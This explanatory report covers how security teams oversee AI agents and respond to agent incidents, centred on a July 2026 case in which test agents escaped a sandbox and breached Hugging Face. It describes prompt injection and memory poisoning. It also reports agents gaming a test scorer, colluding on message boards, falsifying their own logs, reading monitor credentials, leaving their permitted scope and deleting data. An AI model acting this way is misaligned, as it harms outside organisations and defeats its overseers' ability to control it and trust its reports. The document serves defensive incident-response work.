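# Security teams' responsibilities for human oversight and incident response in agentic AI systems

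## AI agents, security teams and the kinds of incident they face

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a refund, while an agent can look up the customer, issue the refund and write to confirm it. Organisations use agents to write code, answer mail and search company records, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent does damage, or someone turns it against the people who run it, the staff who deal with hacked accounts and ransomware usually have to stop it and work out what happened. Most of their methods still apply, but some of their assumptions don't, particularly that harmful activity means an intruder and that a system without an intruder does what its programmers wrote.

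### What an agent consists of

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so engineers surround it with ordinary software, called scaffolding or a harness. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

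The operator writes standing instructions that state the agent's purpose and what it must leave alone. Tools are functions the scaffolding can run, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Memory is a store of notes that the scaffolding saves from one task and gives the model in a later one. Access tokens are digital passes that let the agent use a service until they expire or someone revokes them. Larger systems add sub-agents, which handle parts of a main agent's work, and software to coordinate them.

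Suppose an accounts clerk types, "Did we pay Northgate's March invoice? Let them know." The scaffolding combines the operator's instructions, any stored notes, a list of the available tools and the clerk's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a short, structured request to search the mailbox for the invoice. The scaffolding runs the search, using the token for the mail server, adds the supplier's e-mail to the text and calls the model again. The model now returns a request to check the payments ledger, which shows a payment on 4 April. On the third call the model drafts a reply to the supplier, which the scaffolding sends, and on the fourth it produces an answer for the clerk. The task takes four model calls and three uses of tools, and nobody fixed the order of the steps in advance.

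The supplier's e-mail went into the same text as the operator's instructions, because the model receives data and commands as one stream with no reliable marker between them. If the e-mail had contained a line in white letters on a white background telling the reader to forward all recent invoices to an outside address, the model might have treated that line as an order. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in content it reads. Security writers call it indirect when, as here, the attacker plants the text in an e-mail or web page. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent's own token already allows it to send mail. If the scaffolding saves the hostile line as a note, the line reappears in later tasks. Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group that publishes a response framework for AI systems, lists this "memory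 poisoning" as a threat separate from prompt injection.

### The teams and the incident cycle

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for security problems and responds first. It works from alerts, such as a login from an unusual place or a burst of outgoing data. When an alert turns out to be a real incident, the incident response team takes over. That team handles the case from containment (stopping the incident from spreading or doing more harm) through to the final review. Many organisations hire outside firms to do one or both of these jobs.

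*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, is the general guide to this work in the United States. According to the guide, incident handlers confirm that an incident has occurred, gather evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, trace the cause and restore operations. They rarely do this alone, since lawyers, system administrators and the owners of the affected systems also have a part. Senior management may make the decision to shut down a critical service. The guide advises organisations to record in advance which roles have the authority to disconnect or switch off equipment.

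Nelson and colleagues divide incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, knowing what the organisation runs and where it is exposed, and keeping safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover handling the incident itself. A category called Improvement sits between these two groups, collecting lessons from every function and feeding them back to all six. The 2012 edition drew the process as a circle, with a separate phase for lessons at the end. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually close one within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want lessons passed on as soon as they are learned.

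For the invoice agent, Govern means deciding who may switch it off, Identify means listing it and its tokens, and Protect means keeping it out of payroll. Detect means the SOC notices forty outgoing messages instead of the usual three. Respond means revoking the mail token, and Recover means bringing the agent back once the team knows what went wrong.

The guide's definition of an incident fits agents less neatly. Nelson and colleagues take it from US law. The first part covers anything that endangers, or is about to endanger, the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or systems "without lawful authority". The second covers breaches, or imminent threats of a breach, of the law or of the organisation's rules on security and acceptable use. If the invoice agent deletes the ledger using a token that permits deletion, whether it acted without lawful authority could be argued either way. A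 written policy against deleting ledgers would make the deletion an incident under the second part. A team without such a policy may spend the first hour arguing about who should handle it. NIST intends to revise the guide, and its November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 among the future work from a workshop with more than 400 participants.

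### Four kinds of incident

At that workshop, in May 2026, two researchers from the institute proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on the security of an AI system, such as prompt injection or theft of the model (AI "as the object"), from harm that arises through misuse or malfunction (AI "as the subject"). The second category is very wide, since it includes both a state-run hacking campaign and a model that invents facts. A response team would handle those two quite differently, so it helps to split the category further and work with four kinds of incident.

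In an attack on an AI agent, someone with no authority over the agent gets it to act for them. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Injected text can therefore come from a large supplier as well as from criminals, who were developing tools for the purpose, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Researchers have not found agents hard to break. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that did it in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory. During such an incident, the adversary may still be active, and the hostile text remains in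 the mailbox or on the web page where the next agent will read it. The security team must find that text, clear it from the agent's memory, check which other agents have read it, and revoke the tokens of any agent that followed it.

Agents can also cause incidents without an attacker. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a deletion allegedly carried out by a developer's coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains the technical cause. A junction is a folder entry that points to a different folder, and a program that deletes its apparent contents can delete the real files in that other folder. Responding to such an incident involves stopping the agent, restoring the files from backup and changing whatever let one command affect so many files, but there is no intruder to look for.

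In a third kind of incident, an agent breaks its limits although nobody, friendly or hostile, told it to. On 28 July 2026 the security team at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. The institute had run one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some of the agents had sent people malicious files, and some had left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. After ending the run in an incident like this, the team still has to look for what the agent left behind, examine other runs of the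 same model with the same set-up, and contact the outsiders whom the agent reached.

Lastly, an outside attacker can use their own agents. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state actor who runs cyber operations through multiple accounts at an AI provider, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, mentions AI that makes an attacker a "stronger phisher". In 2026 the Spanish data protection authority received its first report of a data breach by an AI agent, which had modified personal data and accessed invoices (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*; Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). The victim of such an attack cannot shut the agent down and has no record of its instructions. They can only respond as they would to any intrusion, by closing accounts and blocking connections,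 and must keep up with the attacker's software. If the agent changed data, they must also find out which records are still accurate.

The same event can be a different kind of incident for each party involved. Scientific American notes that some of AISI's agents planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. For AISI, that was an agent out of bounds. For the owner of any coding agent that read the text, it would have been a prompt injection attack, and for the people who received the malicious files, it was an attempted intrusion by someone else's agent. A SOC often won't know in the first minutes which kind of incident it has, because data leaving the network looks much the same in all four. Cutting off access makes sense whenever the team controls the agent. Whether the team then searches for an adversary, searches for anything the agent left behind or simply restores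 the files depends on the diagnosis.

### The October 2026 Key Practices

US agencies issued the *Key Practices* in October 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations. One of those cases was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where companies test models. The document uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" agents throughout, which Johnson says the government now prefers, but its definitions apply to AI agents generally.

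The NIST, NSA and CISA document defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set these policies, controls or measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent found a colleague's password and tried it, and failed only because the password had expired, that would probably be a near-miss.

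"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection or a backdoored model therefore count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. In the agencies' terms, the clerk's agent that forwards invoices because of a hidden instruction has been attacked but has not escaped control. This definition separates attacks from loss of control, but a team can apply it only after finding out whether there was a hostile instruction, which may take days. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "outside of the user's intent", which would also cover the actions of a prompt-injected agent.

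The word "implicit" in the definition also matters. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the agents did not break out of anything. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing online. If the definition covered only explicit limits, one could argue that there was no limit to break. Because it also covers implicit ones, sending malicious files to strangers plainly qualifies as a control incident. Milder cases will be harder to judge, and a SOC cannot set an alert for a rule nobody has written down. Including implicit limits also blurs the line between an error and a control incident. A coding agent that deletes files well outside the folder it was working on has arguably broken an implicit limit, whatever the cause.

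A control incident need not be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies point out that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is something that happens to a computer system or its data. For example, an agent can cause a control incident without any hacking by making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission.

The document sets out ten practices in five stages.

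| Stage | Practices, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents. 2. Get staff and organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitoring and protect it from tampering. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Curb unwanted activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
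| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Inform the government. 10. Publish what others can use. |

All ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and the agencies say only that they "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. In its press release, however, the NSA strongly encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt them. A company that rents its invoice agent from a supplier can use the definitions and the five stages as they stand. But some of the advice, such as closing off the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the model's trained numerical values), is written for organisations that have the model in house.

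### What makes agents harder to handle than ordinary software

Speed is the most visible difficulty. In the Claude Code case, the agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. An analyst who opened the alert after one minute would have found some 28,000 files already gone. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported a worse case from April 2026, in which the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A faulty script can delete files just as fast, but a person writes it and others have the chance to read and test it before it runs, whereas an agent may run a command a moment after composing it.

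Agents also cause damage using legitimate access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a production whose staff had given an agent access to the server that held the finished season. Much of a SOC's tooling is designed to detect signs of a break-in, such as stolen passwords or malicious programs, which are absent in a case like this. The token is valid and the log shows an authorised account deleting files it had permission to delete, so only someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do can tell that anything is wrong.

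The third difficulty is that agents' behaviour varies between runs. NIST, NSA and CISA list agents' "nondeterministic nature" among the things that take them beyond established security practice. In the AISI tests, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8 per cent. If each run carried that risk independently, a tester who tried the challenge five times would have about a 65 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tried it ten times about a 43 per cent chance. The 8 per cent rate pools models that differed a great deal. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also took place with safeguards off, so the rate is not an estimate for an agent in an office. But tests can miss any intermittent fault in the same way, so a clean test is weak evidence that an agent is safe to launch or that a repair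 has worked. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident.

### Three forms of human oversight

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts or after it has acted.

When an action needs prior approval, the agent's request waits at an approval gate until a person allows it. This is the only form of oversight in which a human could have stopped the nine-second deletion. It is also the slowest, and it works only if the person understands the request and has time to consider it. The Coalition for Secure AI grades agents partly by whether they need such approval. Its "partially autonomous" systems work independently but seek approval for critical decisions, and its fully autonomous ones need no human supervision.

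In the second form, watching and intervening, the agent proceeds without asking while someone follows its activity and can halt it. This suits harm that builds up over minutes or hours. AISI's containment within an hour is an example, but the hour began at discovery, and the agents had by then already reached people outside. The watcher may also be another AI system. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, testified to Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because of the volume of data. The agencies caution against relying on such systems alone.

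Review afterwards means reading all or a sample of the records of what the agent did. It prevents nothing in the run under review, but it takes little effort and can reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as an agent searching more of the mailbox each week than its tasks require. It is enough by itself only where someone can undo the action.

One agent can be under all three kinds of oversight. The clerk's agent might search the mailbox and the ledger freely, with a weekly review of a sample of its searches. It might send routine replies while the SOC watches for an unusual number of them. And it might need the clerk's approval before it writes to an address the company has never used.

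## How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. For several days, Hugging Face could not identify the attacker, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The incident now has a fuller public record than any other agent incident. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings.

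OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most its models could do, as AISI did in its own tests. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal Artifactory server, which could reach the internet.

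### Warning signs from May to July

Agents had been misusing the package server for two months before the intrusion, in both training runs and tests. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to attack the package server. It failed, but left a file there. | No response reported |
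| 12–13 May | One agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own. Another agent used a Hugging Face access token that it had found in public. | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the internal network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
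| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought the server down. | Responders opened a security incident and took the server offline. |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new exchange of notes. | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. |

OpenAI described the incident in early August at Black Hat, a security conference. Working from the video, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compiled a chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that shows no contact with Hugging Face before July. The technical report later disclosed that a Hugging Face token had been used on 13 May, about eight weeks before the first contact in Willison's chronology. It also disclosed that on 26 May agents in unrelated research had used publicly exposed tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion.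 Still, neither company's account mentions anyone telling Hugging Face in May that agents were using other people's credentials on its platform.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The clearest failure to act followed the alert of 27 June. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly found that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to a known test looks explained. SOCs close many alerts on those grounds, but in this authorised test the agents' targets were unauthorised.

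Staff may also have raised the problem with senior management. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had e-mailed executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a passage saying that executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The newspaper had seen messages but did not name the employees, and Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry. The report is consistent with OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

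### The July outage and the first repair

The package server failed late on Saturday 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had also blocked the flaw the agents had exploited, removed the login all the agents shared and brought a rebuilt server online. OpenAI then reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

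The team contained the damage, kept the evidence, fixed the vulnerability and told the supplier, which was a sound response for a hacked server. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. But agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That afternoon they started a second message board using a different method.

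Published accounts differ on how the first board disappeared. Willison lists the deletion of the agents' messages among OpenAI's repairs, and Axios also reported that the company cleared the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, describes the clearing as only a side effect of rebuilding the server. If responders deleted the messages on purpose, they must have known about the board, but OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant.

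A team in the company had seen activity on the board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had identified it a week before the outage, but neither finding seems to have reached the leaders in July. They saw a hacked server and repaired it. If they had known that agents were teaching each other how to get out, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off until someone had also examined the model.

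### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's reconstruction, an agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July, so they had been running commands there for more than 31 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company uses the model to sort security signals from daily noise, and the correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. Responders then closed the flaws the intruder had used to get in, removed its footholds and rebuilt the affected servers. They replaced the credentials it had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. They also checked the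 company's public models and software packages for tampering and found none. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend slowed its response, though the company does not say so. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, its outage and its decisive alert of 19 July also fell on weekends. Anyone who leaves agents running over a weekend needs someone on duty who can stop them.

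The two companies held different parts of the evidence. On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later found from the agents' own records that the agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a model that only a few OpenAI staff could use. Hugging Face had no way of identifying it, and suspected either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

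### Commercial models that refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face's responders gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours, while such work would usually take days.

The responders first tried leading commercial models through the providers' services. Analysing the attack meant submitting the attacker's commands and malicious files, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

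Wijk and colleagues, the outside reviewers at OpenAI, had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records. The filters interfered until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access, which they call crucial to their work. A company in the middle of an incident may have no contact at a model provider to ask for such access.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises teams not to assume their response tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because hosting AI models is its business. An ordinary company that hadn't prepared would have to find the hardware, install a model and learn its weaknesses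 during the incident.

### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity involving the package server, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

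On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intruder stole them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own evidence. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

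Luck played some part in the discovery. The alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about an attack on OpenAI itself and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the discovery would probably have depended on Hugging Face recognising the server's name.

Cleaning up took much longer than stopping the tests. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model had found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator rights. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July OpenAI found one more version and shut it down as well.

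### What the outside reviewers found

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 25 July that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the intrusion for others to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). A month later, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day.

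Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the second message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never appeared on the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Operators therefore cannot count on agents to report one another.

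The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they sought Hugging Face's data to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

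Wijk and colleagues describe several limits to their review. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI or the quality of OpenAI's response. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of who knew what before the intrusion. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

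The reviewers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. It made mistakes that they were slow to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the reviewers found only small-scale trials of this method. The count of agents is fairly reliable because it is based on stored messages that the reviewers could match to transcripts. Their account of the agents' reasoning depends more on what GPT-5.6 Sol selected for them.

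In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers involved in the investigation, and that three former employees had published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whoever is right, the dispute may make staff elsewhere warier of investigating their own employer's incidents.

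### OpenAI's change of view and its new response plan

OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, because its agents had compromised another company's platform. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to misalignment, meaning here that, to solve hard tasks, the models used methods their developers never intended. The paper's figures support this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had learned not to give up, so when they could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way.

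A security team can repair a server, but it may not be able to judge whether a model will try the same thing again. OpenAI concluded that incidents like this one do not fit neatly into its existing safety or security categories and can need specialists from several teams. It is therefore centralising its incident response and adding a procedure for misalignment to its response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviour triggers which level of response, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

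OpenAI also introduced a rule that it expects responders to pause the activity behind one of the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, a page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading stored secrets. On 27 June, responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule helps only if the monitoring system grades an alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still building the tools to stop every affected test across the company.

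The new alerts come partly from software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but it did not monitor these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident closely and using hindsight to improve the monitors used in its investigation. A different kind of misbehaviour could be harder to catch.

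### An ordinary security failure or a new kind of incident

Much of the case looks like an ordinary security failure. Hundreds of agents shared one login, valid credentials were exposed on public websites, and a test environment without internet access depended on a server that had it. Staff saw an alert and let the activity continue. SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the remedies are familiar (least privilege, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of accounts that software uses) and that only the intruder's speed and autonomy were new. A security expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* called the talk of rogue AI overblown, though he considered the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face's systems a massive shift. OpenAI also accepts that groups of agents do not change the rules of intrusion.

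Others see a new kind of incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task by unintended means. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents in this case exploited several previously unknown flaws, so patching known flaws promptly would not have closed every route. They also did not behave like a typical criminal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution.

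The failed repair in early July is the best evidence that security alone does not explain the case. Closing the hole a human intruder used and cancelling the stolen passwords forces the intruder to find a new way in. OpenAI did both, but then started the same kind of agents again inside its own network. The research model had also been in training while earlier agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind that model. Rebuilding a server could not remove behaviour the model had learned. After an incident like this, a team has to repair the system and keep the model switched off until someone has examined its behaviour.

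That does not excuse the earlier decisions. A company has some interest in calling its incident unprecedented, because that makes missed alerts seem easier to forgive. Stopping the test on 27 June would have required only a rule that agents caught outside their permitted area must stop, not a theory of misalignment.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also made similar disclosures that summer. Astral Codex Ten mentions a comparable incident at Anthropic a few months before the one at Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. Because four developers have reported such cases, the fault is unlikely to lie only in how OpenAI ran one server. It is less clear how often agents would do this in everyday use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran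 with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

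## Naming owners, severity levels and escalation paths

After the July intrusion, OpenAI began to specify who may pause a run and who may approve a restart. Every organisation with agents has to settle the same questions. It can do so only for agents it knows about, so the first step is to list them.

### The agent inventory

Security teams already keep lists of servers and laptops. Such a list might include the machine that runs the invoice agent, but it would not show which mailbox the agent reads or whom to call about the agent. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026) asks for a unique identity for each agent, a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of its credentials. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, would add a map of the data that flows in and out and a note of how the system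 tends to fail. A full entry for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Accounts payable manager and senior clerk, by name, with mobile numbers | Finding someone who knows what the agent should be doing |
| Purpose and limits | Answers questions about supplier invoices. Must not open payroll or change the ledger. | Recognising a breach |
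| Model and version | Supplier, exact version, date of last change | Checking whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Tools | Search mailbox, read ledger, send mail | Judging the worst it could do |
| Identity and tokens | Its own service account, one mail token, one ledger token, expiry dates | Knowing what to revoke |
| Data and memory | Supplier mail, payment records, saved notes | Working out what may have leaked or need cleaning |
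| Dependants | The month-end reporting agent reads its notes | Seeing what else may be wrong, or will break |
| Way to stop it | Pause button in the console, then revoke the mail token. Clerks take over by hand. | Acting without a meeting |
| Approval and review | Finance director, 3 March. Next review 3 September. | Spotting an agent that has outlived its purpose |

People tend to overlook the agents that rely on another agent's output. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at launch, and over time other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains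 all the agent's access and can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate. Anyone tracing that incident would need to know which agents had acted on the procurement agent's output.

In the same example, the entry goes out of date when engineers add a tool and nobody edits the list. One remedy is for the staff who issue tokens to refuse any request without an inventory entry number and to record each new token in the entry themselves. Agents should not share accounts. Goli points out that shared accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to attribute an action, and if five agents use one login, revoking it stops all five.

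### Agents nobody registered

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered a previously unknown agent, and 41 per cent had done so several times. Sixty-five per cent reported at least one incident involving an agent, with consequences including data exposure (61 per cent), disruption (43 per cent) and financial loss (35 per cent). Only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents, so old agents often keep their access tokens when they are no longer needed.

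Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. People who answer an online survey about agent security are probably not a random sample, so the margin of error of four or five percentage points for a random sample of 418 may not apply. The Alliance's headline that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents also overstates the answers, because respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered. 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of all respondents were confident despite having found agents they didn't know about. This may partly reflect competence, because teams that search properly find more agents, though the Alliance treats it as a contradiction.

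The incident figure is less stable. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey for the security company Zenity published five days earlier, put the share of organisations with an agent incident at 47 per cent. The 18-point gap between two surveys by the same organisation suggests that the result depends heavily on who answers and what they count as an incident. Neither number is a reliable rate for businesses in general, but they are reason enough to do a search, which takes little effort.

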